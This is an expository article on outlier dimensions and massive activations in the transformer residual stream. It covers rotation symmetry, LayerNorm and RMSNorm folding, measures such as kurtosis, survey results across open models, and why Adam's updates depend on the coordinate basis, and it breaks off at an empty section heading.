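# Outlier dimensions and basis alignment in the transformer residual stream

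## The residual stream and why its coordinates should not matter

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector of d numbers, and revises those vectors in a series of layers until the last layer yields a prediction of the next token. The vector carried from layer to layer for one token is the residual stream. Each of its d numbers is a coordinate, also called a dimension or channel, and d ranges from several hundred in small models to many thousands in large ones.

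In trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values far larger than all the others. This is odd, because the architecture gives almost no reason for any single coordinate to matter. If we rotate the residual stream's coordinate system and adjust the weights to match, the network computes the same function with different values in its coordinates.

### Reading, adding and normalising

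*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of a stream that layers read from and add to. An embedding matrix supplies the first vector x for each token. Each layer has two blocks, and each block computes something from x and adds the result to x.

The attention block moves information between tokens. It multiplies every token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. An output matrix maps this sum back to d coordinates. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time:

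x ← x + U φ(W x)

W maps the d coordinates to a hidden layer, typically four times as wide. The function φ acts on each hidden number separately. ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero. U maps the result back to d coordinates. After the last layer, one more matrix, called the head, turns x into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

In most current models a block does not read x directly but a normalised copy of it, which keeps the numbers in a range where training is stable. The older method, from *Layer Normalization* (2016), is LayerNorm:

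LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / s + bᵢ

Here μ is the mean of the d coordinates and s their standard deviation. The scale gᵢ and the offset bᵢ are learned, one of each per coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed leaving out the mean:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + …) / d)

RMS(x) is the length of x divided by √d, so RMSNorm puts every vector on a sphere of radius √d before applying the learned scale. "Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" (2019) reports that the simpler RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent. Widely used open-weight models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, have since adopted it.

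All the matrices start as random numbers. At each training step, a program measures the loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that came next. It then computes the gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the model's predictions and has no term for the coordinates of the residual stream.

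### What makes a basis privileged

A privileged basis is a coordinate system whose axes differ systematically from random directions because of the architecture or training. The original definition, in the 2021 framework, covered only cases where some part of the architecture encourages the model's features to line up with the axes. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in the vector space.

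The hidden layer of a feed-forward block has a privileged basis in this sense, because φ acts on one coordinate at a time. For example, ReLU leaves the hidden vector (5, 5) unchanged. But if the vector is first rotated by 90 degrees, it becomes (−5, 5), and ReLU turns that into (0, 5). Rotating back then gives (5, 0) instead of (5, 5). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that an elementwise nonlinearity breaks a rotational invariance that a purely linear network would have.

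No such function acts on the residual stream. Every block reads the stream through a full matrix, which mixes all d coordinates, and adds to it through another full matrix. For this reason, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues listed the tokens, the attention patterns and the feed-forward activations as the only vectors in a transformer with a privileged basis, and advised against looking for meaning in single coordinates of the stream. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether features line up with it, but they need not, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

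### The rotation symmetry, step by step

Let R be a d × d orthogonal matrix, so that RᵀR = I. Multiplying by R preserves lengths and angles. We call any such matrix a "rotation", including reflections. Ignoring normalisation for now, we change the weights as follows.

1. Multiply the embeddings by R. Every token now starts with Rx in place of x.
2. Replace each reading matrix W by WRᵀ. The block then computes WRᵀRx = Wx. The rotation has cancelled before the nonlinearity, and the hidden layer holds exactly the numbers it held before.
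3. Replace each writing matrix U by RU. The block now adds RUφ(Wx) to the stream.
4. The new stream is Rx + RUφ(Wx) = R(x + Uφ(Wx)), which is the rotated version of the old one. The next block therefore starts from the same situation, and the argument repeats through all the layers.
5. Replace the head H by HRᵀ. The scores are HRᵀRx = Hx, as before.

The same argument applies to the attention block, with the query, key and value matrices in place of W. The queries and keys do not change, so the attention weights do not change either. Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, the whole network must use the same R.

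Two dimensions are enough to see it happen. Let the stream hold x = (10, 0), with everything on the first coordinate, and let the reading matrix W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, −1). Then Wx = (20, 10). Choose the rotation R with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The rotated stream is Rx = (6, 8), and the new reading matrix WRᵀ has the rows (0.4, 2.2) and (1.4, 0.2). Its output is

0.4 × 6 + 2.2 × 8 = 20 and 1.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 10,

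the same as before. Suppose the block then adds (0, 5), for a total of (10, 5). In the rotated network it adds R(0, 5) = (−4, 3) to (6, 8) and arrives at (2, 11), which is R(10, 5). The first coordinate was the largest in one network and is the smaller one in the other, and no output differs.

### Why only rotations pass through RMSNorm

Nothing in the five steps needs R to be orthogonal. With an invertible matrix A and its inverse in place of R and Rᵀ they work equally well, and this is how Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) state the argument in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. The restriction comes from the normalisation layers. RMSNorm without its learned scale divides a vector by a number that depends only on the vector's length. A rotation preserves length, so

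RMSNorm(Rx) = R RMSNorm(x),

and the next reading matrix can undo R as if the norm were not there.

A stretch fails this test. Suppose A doubles the first coordinate, and consider two tokens, (10, 0) and (0, 10). The stretch turns them into (20, 0) and (0, 10), and RMSNorm then scales both to the same length. The next matrix, which has absorbed the inverse of A, halves the first coordinate, so the first token ends up at half its correct size while the second is unaffected. In general, the stretch multiplies the result by ‖x‖ / ‖Ax‖, which varies from token to token, so no fixed weight can correct it. This factor is constant only if A is a rotation or a rotation times a fixed number.

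*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proved this result for transformers with unscaled RMSNorm, from the embedding to the head, and named it computational invariance.

### Mean subtraction, learned scales and how to fold them away

Real normalisation layers depend on the coordinate system in two ways. One is LayerNorm's mean subtraction, which removes the component of x along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). A general rotation moves that direction, but the all-ones direction makes the same angle with every axis, so mean subtraction favours no coordinate.

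The learned scales do treat the axes individually. If the scales for the two coordinates in the example are 2 and 1, scaling (10, 0) gives (20, 0), which R turns into (12, 16). Rotating first gives (6, 8), and scaling that gives (12, 8), so rotating before scaling is no longer equivalent to rotating after it. *KroQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing image-generating transformers, tests both norms numerically. It compares normalising 32 random vectors of 64 coordinates directly with rotating them, normalising and rotating back. The largest discrepancy was 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, which is rounding error, and 0.92 for LayerNorm.

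Folding removes both obstacles by absorbing them into neighbouring weights. The next matrix W receives the normalised vector with coordinate i multiplied by gᵢ. Multiplying column i of W by gᵢ has the same effect, so every scale can then be set to 1. LayerNorm's offset b contributes a constant Wb, which can be added to the bias of the next linear map.

Mean subtraction folds instead into the weights that write to the stream. It is a linear map, M = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is the all-ones vector. Ashkboos and colleagues apply M to the embeddings and to every output matrix. Every contribution to the stream then has mean zero, as does their sum, and the norm no longer needs to subtract the mean. The standard deviation of a mean-zero vector equals its RMS, so what remains is RMSNorm without a scale, which again allows any rotation. *ConQuR* (2026) describes folding the scale and then absorbing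 one shared rotation as normal practice for models that normalise before each block.

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) works out which symmetries remain without folding. If the learned scales distinguish every pair of coordinates, an RMSNorm model allows only reorderings of the coordinates combined with sign flips, and a LayerNorm model allows only reorderings and a flip of all signs together. These changes can move a large value to another coordinate, but they can't spread it across several. Sweeney applied these allowed changes to seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and their outputs changed by at most 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which lacks that symmetry because it uses LayerNorm, changed the outputs by more than 100.

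Folding does not work in OLMo 2, an open model family. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes its design, which normalises the output of a block instead of its input: h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x)). The learned scale then acts just before the addition. It cannot be folded into the output matrix, because the division by the RMS lies between them, or into the next matrix, because that matrix acts on the whole sum and the scale applies to only one term. Such a model writes to its stream through one adjustable factor per coordinate, so there is somewhat more reason to treat its axes as special.

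For the usual designs, the symmetry is mathematically exact and very nearly holds in finite-precision arithmetic. In March 2023, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested a language model whose norm did not subtract the mean and used a single scale for all coordinates. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that read from or wrote to the stream. The loss was about 3.02 before the change, and its average increase was far smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

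Later work used the same operation for quantization, which stores weights or activations with few bits by rounding each number to a coarse grid. A single very large number forces wider spacing in the grid, so the smaller numbers lose precision. Methods such as *QuaRot* (2024) therefore rotate a trained model before rounding it.

### What the symmetry predicts

If all rotated copies of a model have the same loss, we have no reason to expect training to end at a copy whose features line up with the axes. The natural guess is that each feature points in a random direction. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, so their average is 1/d and a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d. With d = 4,096, a feature of length 64 therefore adds roughly 1, positive or negative, to each coordinate of the stream.

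Some coordinates will be larger in magnitude than others by chance, but not by much. You can draw a random direction by sampling d independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1, so the coordinates of a random direction behave like Gaussian draws. Among 4,096 such draws, the largest is usually about four times the typical size. Adding more features does not change this, because a sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian. On this account, no coordinate should be far larger than the rest, let alone the same one across many tokens.

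The prediction needs more than the symmetry of the function, because equal loss for all rotated copies does not determine which copy training reaches. Random initial weights have no preferred axes, at least when they are drawn from a Gaussian, but the optimizer's update rule might. The norms' learned scales could also matter, since they are folded into the weights only after training. During training they are separate parameters, one per coordinate, and could influence which coordinates end up with large values. If the same few coordinates are extreme across most tokens, then something in the training process or in the unfolded norms has broken the symmetry.

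## Outliers in trained models: kinds, sizes and measures

Trained transformers break this prediction in two different ways, and papers often treat the two as one.

An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is much larger than the others on most tokens, whatever the text. Its values are typically several to a few dozen times the ordinary size, and a model may have one to a few dozen of these dimensions. A massive activation is a single extreme value, in one coordinate of one token. The token is usually the first in the text or a delimiter such as a full stop or a line break. The value can be 1,000 to 10,000 times the ordinary size, and a text of several thousand tokens often contains fewer than ten massive activations.

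We can write the residual stream at one layer as a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. An outlier dimension is a column in which most of the numbers are large. A massive activation is a single enormous number in a column where most of the other numbers look normal.

Massive activations and outlier dimensions also occur at different depths. Massive activations appear in the early layers, stay nearly constant through the middle ones and disappear near the output. Outlier dimensions occur at all depths, but Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* that they tend to be most common in the last layer, where there were no massive activations.

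### First findings in BERT

Two teams independently found outlier dimensions in BERT, Google's 2018 model for filling in masked words, and in related models. For *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) collected 3.68 million token vectors, each with 768 coordinates, from all layers of BERT-base. Coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6 percent of them. In RoBERTa-base, a later model of the same design, coordinate 588 had the highest value in every vector, and coordinate 77 had the lowest in 88 percent.

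Luo and colleagues suspected that outliers come from the positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's place in the sentence. They trained RoBERTa-base from scratch with and without them, and only the model with positional embeddings developed an outlier. However, the other model learned very little, which weakens this evidence. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each predicted token, was 354, against 4.3 for the normal model. The normal model's outlier was at coordinate 81 this time, and they attributed the change to different initial weights. Chance therefore seems to determine which coordinate becomes the outlier, as the symmetry would suggest, but it does not explain why an outlier develops.

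In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) instead searched the weights for coordinates whose LayerNorm scale and offset were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base had two, 308 and 381, and up to 95 percent of tokens had abnormally large values there. Setting those few weights to zero seriously damaged the model. In a smaller BERT the team trained, the outlier's scale and offset began to drift away from the rest after about 50,000 steps, around the time the loss began to fall.

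### The threshold of 6

BERT-base has 110 million parameters (adjustable weights). Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, took the question to models of up to 13 billion, because storing activations in 8 bits stopped working at that scale. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it met three conditions:

- its absolute value reached at least 6;
- this happened in the same coordinate in at least 25 percent of the layers;
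- it affected at least 6 percent of the tokens.

They chose a threshold of 6 because keeping every coordinate that reached it in higher precision was enough to stop the loss of quality. They set the other two limits so that the smallest model would have a single outlier.

The outliers were 3 to 20 times larger than the largest values elsewhere, which usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values across all layers, but they occurred in only six coordinates. Within most of these coordinates, the outliers all had the same sign.

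In the best-known result, Dettmers and colleagues found that outliers spread suddenly near 6.7 billion parameters. The jump disappears when they plot the same data against perplexity, where the affected share rises smoothly as models get better, so size was probably a proxy for how well the model had learned. The size at which the jump occurs is also uncertain, because the models on either side of it come from different developers. In EleutherAI's GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, outliers affected 62 percent of layers and 28 percent of tokens. In Meta's model with 6.7 billion, they affected every layer and 75 percent of tokens. The next model down in Meta's series has 2.7 billion parameters, with 52 percent of layers and 18 percent of tokens affected, so the change could lie anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion.

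In 2023 Elhage and colleagues found outliers in a model of only 200 million parameters. They counted every coordinate that exceeded 6 at least once in a batch of 131,072 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280, and the number grew with depth. Dettmers and colleagues found only one to seven in models with 117 million to 13 billion parameters, but the test used by Elhage and colleagues counts a coordinate even if it has just one large value.

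### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Mingjie Sun et al., 2024) described the second kind of outlier. It defines a massive activation as a value that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median absolute value at that layer. The table gives the paper's results for three open-weight models.

| Model | Coordinates | Two largest values | Median | Tokens |
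|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | first token; first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | first token, delimiters, words such as "and" and "of" |

In LLaMA2-70B the largest value was above 15,000. These large values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. In that model the large values are absent after layer 1, appear in layer 2 and stay almost unchanged until layer 30 of 32.

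Mingjie Sun et al. then checked whether massive activations were the same phenomenon as the outlier dimensions reported earlier. They applied a version of the threshold-of-6 test to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions. None of these was among the coordinates where the same models have massive activations.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun et al. (2026) confirmed the pattern in seven newer models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. They placed nearly every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, at the start of a text, and between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of tokens produced massive activations there. The effect depends mostly on the token's position and little on its meaning.

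### Growth during training

Neither kind of outlier is present at the start of training. EleutherAI's Pythia models are useful for studying how outliers develop because EleutherAI published more than 150 snapshots of each model's training. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) found that kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails explained below, grows as the Pythia models train.

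*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon et al., 2025) tracks the ratio of the largest value to the median in nine Pythia models. By the end of training, the ratio reached 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 at 1.4 billion and 3,200 at 12 billion. It was still rising in the middle layers when training stopped, but in many of the first and last layers it peaked early and then declined. In the smallest model, the largest value never reached 100, so the 2024 definition would have missed it even though it stood out just as clearly.

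### Models of 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent survey is *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* by Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026). They ran the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through 24 models. By their count, 20 still have massive activations, including models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Ling-mini and gpt-oss families. That count may be slightly too high, because the peaks they list for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B are only 59 and 742 times the listed medians.

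The sizes vary enormously:

- Gemma3-27B reaches 696,320, the highest value in the survey.
- gpt-oss-20b, from OpenAI, reaches about 43,000, and Qwen3-32B about 35,000.
- Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its weights for each token, reaches 1,512.
- Three of the four Qwen3.5 models fail the test because their values are so low, with peaks between 122 and 956.

Larger models usually have larger peaks than smaller models in the same family, but size predicts very little across families. There is also no steady trend over time. Peaks rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5, while they rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. The Gemma 3 models were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, and the Gemma 2 models were not. This difference is unlikely to explain the rise, since instruction tuning in Qwen2.5 left the peak almost unchanged at two sizes and lowered it at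 the third.

The models also differ in how the peak changes with depth. In Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, it jumps early and then stays level, as in LLaMA2. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, it grows gradually and often reaches its maximum in the later layers.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Macocco and colleagues looked for outlier dimensions, in the last layer of eight models released between 2022 and 2025. They ranked all absolute values in the layer over 50,000 text fragments and selected the coordinates whose median value fell in the top 1 percent. A model could have no such coordinates, since the largest values could fall on different coordinates in different texts. Every model had some: 4 in OPT-13B, 12 in Llama-3-8B, 24 in OLMo2-13B and 38 in the Qwen model, out of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates per model. On average they were at least eight standard deviations above the mean. In Pythia-12B, most of these coordinates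 were not outliers in earlier layers.

By October 2026, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) had reported a handful of extreme coordinates in every model examined. It cites one exception, a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers replaced the usual optimizer and saw no such outliers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that use a form of attention that needs less compute in some of their layers.

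### Four ways to measure outliers

Let x be the stream vector of one token, with coordinates x₁ to x_d.

**Threshold counts** give the number of coordinates with |xᵢ| above a fixed value such as 6, often with conditions on how many tokens and layers are affected. They are easy to interpret but depend on scale. Doubling every value in the stream would raise the count but leave a normalised copy of the stream unchanged.

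**Per-token kurtosis** compares the fourth powers of the coordinates with their squares:

K(x) = [(x₁⁴ + … + x_d⁴) / d] / [(x₁² + … + x_d²) / d]²

The strict definition first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, but this mean is usually close to zero. Fourth powers give a large coordinate much more weight than squares do, so a single outlier raises K steeply. Elhage and colleagues average K over many tokens.

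**Kurtosis of channel magnitudes** is the version that He and colleagues use. They first summarise each coordinate j over n tokens by its root mean square,

sⱼ = √((x₁ⱼ² + … + xₙⱼ²) / n),

where x₁ⱼ is coordinate j of the first token, and then apply the formula for K to s₁, …, s_d. If all coordinates have the same magnitude, the result is 1. If a single coordinate holds everything, the top of the fraction is s⁴/d and the bottom is s⁴/d², so the result is d. The measure therefore runs from 1 to d.

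**The max-to-median ratio** is max |xᵢ| / median |xᵢ|, usually averaged over tokens. It has a minimum of 1 and no upper limit. Like both forms of kurtosis, it stays the same if the whole vector is rescaled.

### Why random directions give a kurtosis of 3

Suppose the stream has no privileged basis and each feature k points in a random direction fₖ, with strength aₖ on the current token. Then

xᵢ = a₁f₁ᵢ + a₂f₂ᵢ + …

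As explained earlier, each xᵢ then behaves like a draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² = (a₁² + a₂² + …) / d, the same for every coordinate. For such a Gaussian, the average of xᵢ² is σ² and the average of xᵢ⁴ is 3σ⁴, so K ≈ 3σ⁴ / (σ²)² = 3.

The feature strengths cancel out, so even one feature a thousand times stronger than all the others leaves the kurtosis at 3 if its direction is random. A value far above 3 therefore means that large features line up with the axes.

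A privileged basis does not always have a kurtosis above 3. If training has given every feature its own axis, so that xᵢ = aᵢ, the basis is as privileged as it could be, but the kurtosis is still 3 when the feature strengths on a token follow a Gaussian distribution. Elhage and colleagues point out this gap and consider it unlikely to matter, because they expect many features to be sparse, meaning inactive on most tokens. Sparsity raises the kurtosis of an aligned basis. If each feature is active with probability p and has a Gaussian strength when it is, the average of xᵢ⁴ is proportional to 3p and the average of xᵢ² to p, so K = 3/p, which is 300 for p = 0.01.

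### A worked example

Take 4,096 coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution and set one of them to 60. The squares of the other 4,095 add up to about 4,095, and their fourth powers to about 3 × 4,095 = 12,285. The outlier adds 60² = 3,600 to the first sum and 60⁴ = 12,960,000 to the second. So

- the mean square is 7,695 / 4,096 ≈ 1.88;
- the mean fourth power is 12,972,285 / 4,096 ≈ 3,167;
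- the kurtosis is 3,167 / 1.88² ≈ 900.

A single coordinate supplies nearly half of the squared length and 99.9 percent of the fourth powers.

A random rotation keeps the vector's length at √7,695 ≈ 88 but randomizes its direction, so its coordinates behave like Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 88/64 ≈ 1.4. The outlier contributes only about 60/64 ≈ 0.9 to a typical coordinate. The largest coordinate drops from 60 to about 5, the max-to-median ratio from 89 to about 6, and the kurtosis from 900 to about 3.

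Elhage and colleagues also measured the kurtosis of real activations from their 200-million-parameter model. It was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the heavy tails were specific to the axes the model was trained with.

### Why figures from different papers do not compare

Two imaginary models each have a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates and process a text of 1,000 tokens. In both models, all layers look alike and all values are standard normal except in one coordinate. In model A, this coordinate is 60 on every token, which makes it an outlier dimension. In model B, it is 2,000 on the first token, which is a massive activation, and standard normal on the rest.

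| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates above 6 on at least 6% of tokens | 1 | 0 |
| Values above 100 and 1,000 times the median | 0 | 1 |
| Per-token kurtosis, averaged | about 900 | about 7 |
| Kurtosis of channel magnitudes | about 900 | about 1,000 |
| Max-to-median ratio, averaged | about 89 | about 9 |

The two kinds of kurtosis give opposite rankings. Computing kurtosis for each token and then averaging almost hides the one extreme token, while averaging the squares over tokens first makes that token dominate the whole column. The second measure, the kurtosis of channel magnitudes, does not distinguish the two kinds of outlier. The baselines also differ, with pure Gaussian noise scoring 3 on the first measure and 1 on the second.

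The size of an outlier also depends on where it is measured. Dettmers and colleagues measured values at the inputs to the attention and feed-forward matrices, after normalisation. Without its learned scale, RMSNorm cannot output a coordinate larger than √d, which is 64 for d = 4,096. A value of 60 at those inputs may come from a value in the thousands in the residual stream, where Mingjie Sun et al. measured.

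The measured maximum also depends on which tokens are included. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum of about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, in line with the 7,968 that Chen and colleagues found, but only 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B. Yet Shangwen Sun et al. found that 99.8 percent of the vocabulary produces massive activations in Llama-3-8B when placed in first position. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that only some tokenizers put a special start marker before the text, so a protocol that measures only the words would include the first position in some models and skip it in others.

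## Why Adam's updates depend on the coordinate system

The loss has a rotation symmetry, which plain gradient descent preserves. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, breaks this symmetry because it adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and a rotation changes which directions correspond to single weights.

### The two update rules

Let θ be the list of all weights, g the gradient of the loss at θ, and η the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the steps. Gradient descent has one line:

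θ ← θ − η g

Adam keeps two running averages per weight, m and v, which both start at zero. At step t it does the following for every weight separately:

1. m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g, the average gradient, or momentum.
2. v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g², the average squared gradient.
3. m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ), to correct for the start at zero.
4. θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Typical settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ between 0.95 and 0.999, and ε = 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero. The common variant AdamW also shrinks all weights by the same small fraction at each step, which doesn't affect the argument here. Because of the division in line 4, a weight whose gradient is always 0.001 moves about as fast as one whose gradient is always 1.

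A second run starts from the rotated weights Rθ and uses a loss that undoes the rotation before evaluating the original loss. By the chain rule, the gradient of this new loss is Rg. Gradient descent moves to Rθ − ηRg = R(θ − ηg), which is the rotation of the point the first run reaches. The same holds at every later step, so gradient descent is rotation equivariant.

Line 1 of Adam works the same way in any rotated coordinate system, because averaging rotated gradients gives the same result as rotating their average. This isn't true of line 2, which squares each coordinate of the gradient. For example, rotating g = (3, 1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 2.83), whose squares are (2, 8), but rotating the original squares (9, 1) gives (5.66, 7.07).

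Reordering the coordinates does commute with squaring. Swapping the two gives (1, 3), whose squares are (1, 9), the same result as squaring first and then swapping. Sign flips are harmless too, because they leave v unchanged and flip the sign of m, so the step flips along with the gradient. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, names only reorderings as compatible with Adam, but Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, correctly includes sign flips. Adam therefore applies the same rule to every coordinate axis, but its updates do distinguish the axes from the directions between them.

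### A first step in two dimensions

At the first step, the bias-corrected averages contain only the current gradient, so m̂ = g and v̂ = g². Before scaling by −η, Adam's step is therefore g / (|g| + ε), which is nearly the sign of each coordinate for any β₁ and β₂. For example, the gradient (3, 1) gives a step of about (1, 1).

In the coordinate system rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (1.41, 2.83) and Adam's step is again (1, 1). Rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0). Adam therefore changes only the first weight, whereas it changed both equally in the original coordinates, even though the loss and starting point are equivalent. Gradient descent's step is (3, 1) in both cases after rotating back.

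The two Adam steps have the same length but point 45 degrees apart, with the true gradient between them. At later steps, Adam still computes the ratio m̂ / √v̂ separately for each coordinate, but the ratio also reflects how steady the gradient has been. It is near 1 or −1 for a weight whose gradient hardly changes and near 0 for one whose gradient keeps changing sign.

### Which optimizers pass the test

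Singh studies a simple model whose loss depends on two matrices U and V only through the product UVᵀ. Rotating their shared inner dimension by any rotation Q leaves the loss unchanged, because (UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UVᵀ. The residual stream is likewise a dimension shared by the matrices that write to it and the matrices that read from it, except that one rotation has to apply to all layers at once. An optimizer passes Singh's test if a run started from (UQ, VQ) matches the run started from (U, V), rotated by Q, at every step.

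For a memoryless rule, whose update Φ(G) depends only on the current gradient matrix G, the condition is Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q. Building on a 2021 result by Villar and colleagues, Singh proves that a memoryless rule passes exactly when it has the form

Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ) G

for some matrix-valued function H. Any such rule passes because (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ, so the rotation leaves H unchanged. Conversely, two gradients of the same shape with the same GGᵀ are always rotations of each other, which leaves nothing else for H to depend on. If G is the single row (3, 1), then GGᵀ is the number 10 and H is also just a number. Every memoryless rule that passes must therefore step along the line through (3, 1), and this excludes (1, 1).

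Singh also proves that applying a fixed function φ to each entry of the gradient commutes with rotation only if φ is linear. Rotating (x, 0) by an angle a gives x cos a as the first coordinate, so φ must satisfy φ(x cos a) = φ(x) cos a for every angle. Only functions of the form φ(x) = cx do, which rules out the sign function.

Optimizers with memory need a check of each quantity they store. Four of the nine that Singh examined pass:

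- gradient descent, with or without momentum;
- scalar-Adam, which replaces v with a single average over all weights;
- Muon, which sets every nonzero singular value of the momentum matrix to 1;
- Shampoo, which multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients.

Adam's updates depend on the coordinate system, as do those of RMSProp, Signum, Lion and Adafactor. RMSProp is essentially Adam without momentum, Signum and Lion use the sign of a momentum term, and Adafactor approximates Adam's running average of squared gradients from its row and column sums.

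To test whether this affects what a model learns, Singh used all nine optimizers to reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 measurements. The matrix has 1,600 unknown entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the data. Every optimizer fitted the measurements, but they arrived at different matrices. The table gives each optimizer's average distance from the true matrix, relative to that matrix's size, over three random seeds.

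| Optimizer | Rotation equivariant | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.00 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.13 |
| Scalar-Adam | yes | 0.20 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.29 |
| Lion | no | 0.42 |
| Signum | no | 0.45 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.53 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.54 |
| Adam | no | 0.57 |

The separation was less clear on larger matrices with twice as many steps, where signum recovered the target almost exactly and Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of five sizes. Singh also tried averaging Adam's v along each row, which restores equivariance but lets step sizes differ between rows. This closed only about 30 percent of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. The proofs establish which optimizers depend on the basis, but much of the difference in error comes from uneven step sizes rather than from that dependence.

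### Equivalent attention heads that separate at once

Attention heads have a rotation symmetry of their own. A head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product, so rotating both matrices together does not change the output. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in a pair initially computed the same function but had differently rotated heads, and they received the same data in the same order. In a control pair, the initial weights differed only by random noise of size 10⁻⁷.

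Before training, the outputs of a rotated pair differed by about 0.00002 percent, which is rounding error. After one Adam step they differed by 0.36 percent, roughly 12,000 times the difference in the control. By the end of training, the query-key products differed by 56 percent. With gradient descent and scalar-Adam, the rotated pairs differed only by rounding error. With Muon, the rotated pairs diverged later, but the control pairs diverged by the same amount.

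The separated Adam models performed about equally well. Their validation accuracy differed by at most 0.0023 on the addition task, and in a larger experiment on text the two losses were 1.579 and 1.585.

These experiments rotate coordinates inside the attention heads, not the residual stream. The difference matters for Muon because Singh followed the usual practice of training the embeddings and the output head with Adam. Embeddings write directly to the residual stream, so Adam's coordinate-wise updates still act on the stream's coordinates, even though Muon itself is equivariant.

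### Adam as steepest descent in the max norm

Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss most among all steps of a given size, so the best direction depends on how size is defined. If size means ordinary length, the allowed steps in two dimensions form a disc, and the best one points straight down the gradient. If size means the largest absolute coordinate, which is the max norm, the allowed steps form a square, and the best one is a corner. Steepest descent under the max norm is therefore the sign rule, as *From Geometry to Generalization* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) explains.

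Rotating a square moves its corners, while a disc stays the same. Singh generalises this to steepest descent, which does not depend on how the coordinate axes are rotated if rotation leaves the norm unchanged. The spectral norm behind Muon, which is a matrix's largest singular value, meets this condition, but the max norm does not.

Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024) used this geometry to prove that Adam converges. Their guarantee depends on a smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient can change with distance in the max norm. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Zhang et al., 2024) reports that Xie's team also found that randomly rotating the loss slowed Adam's convergence and worsened their estimate of the constant.

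### What rotation does to training speed

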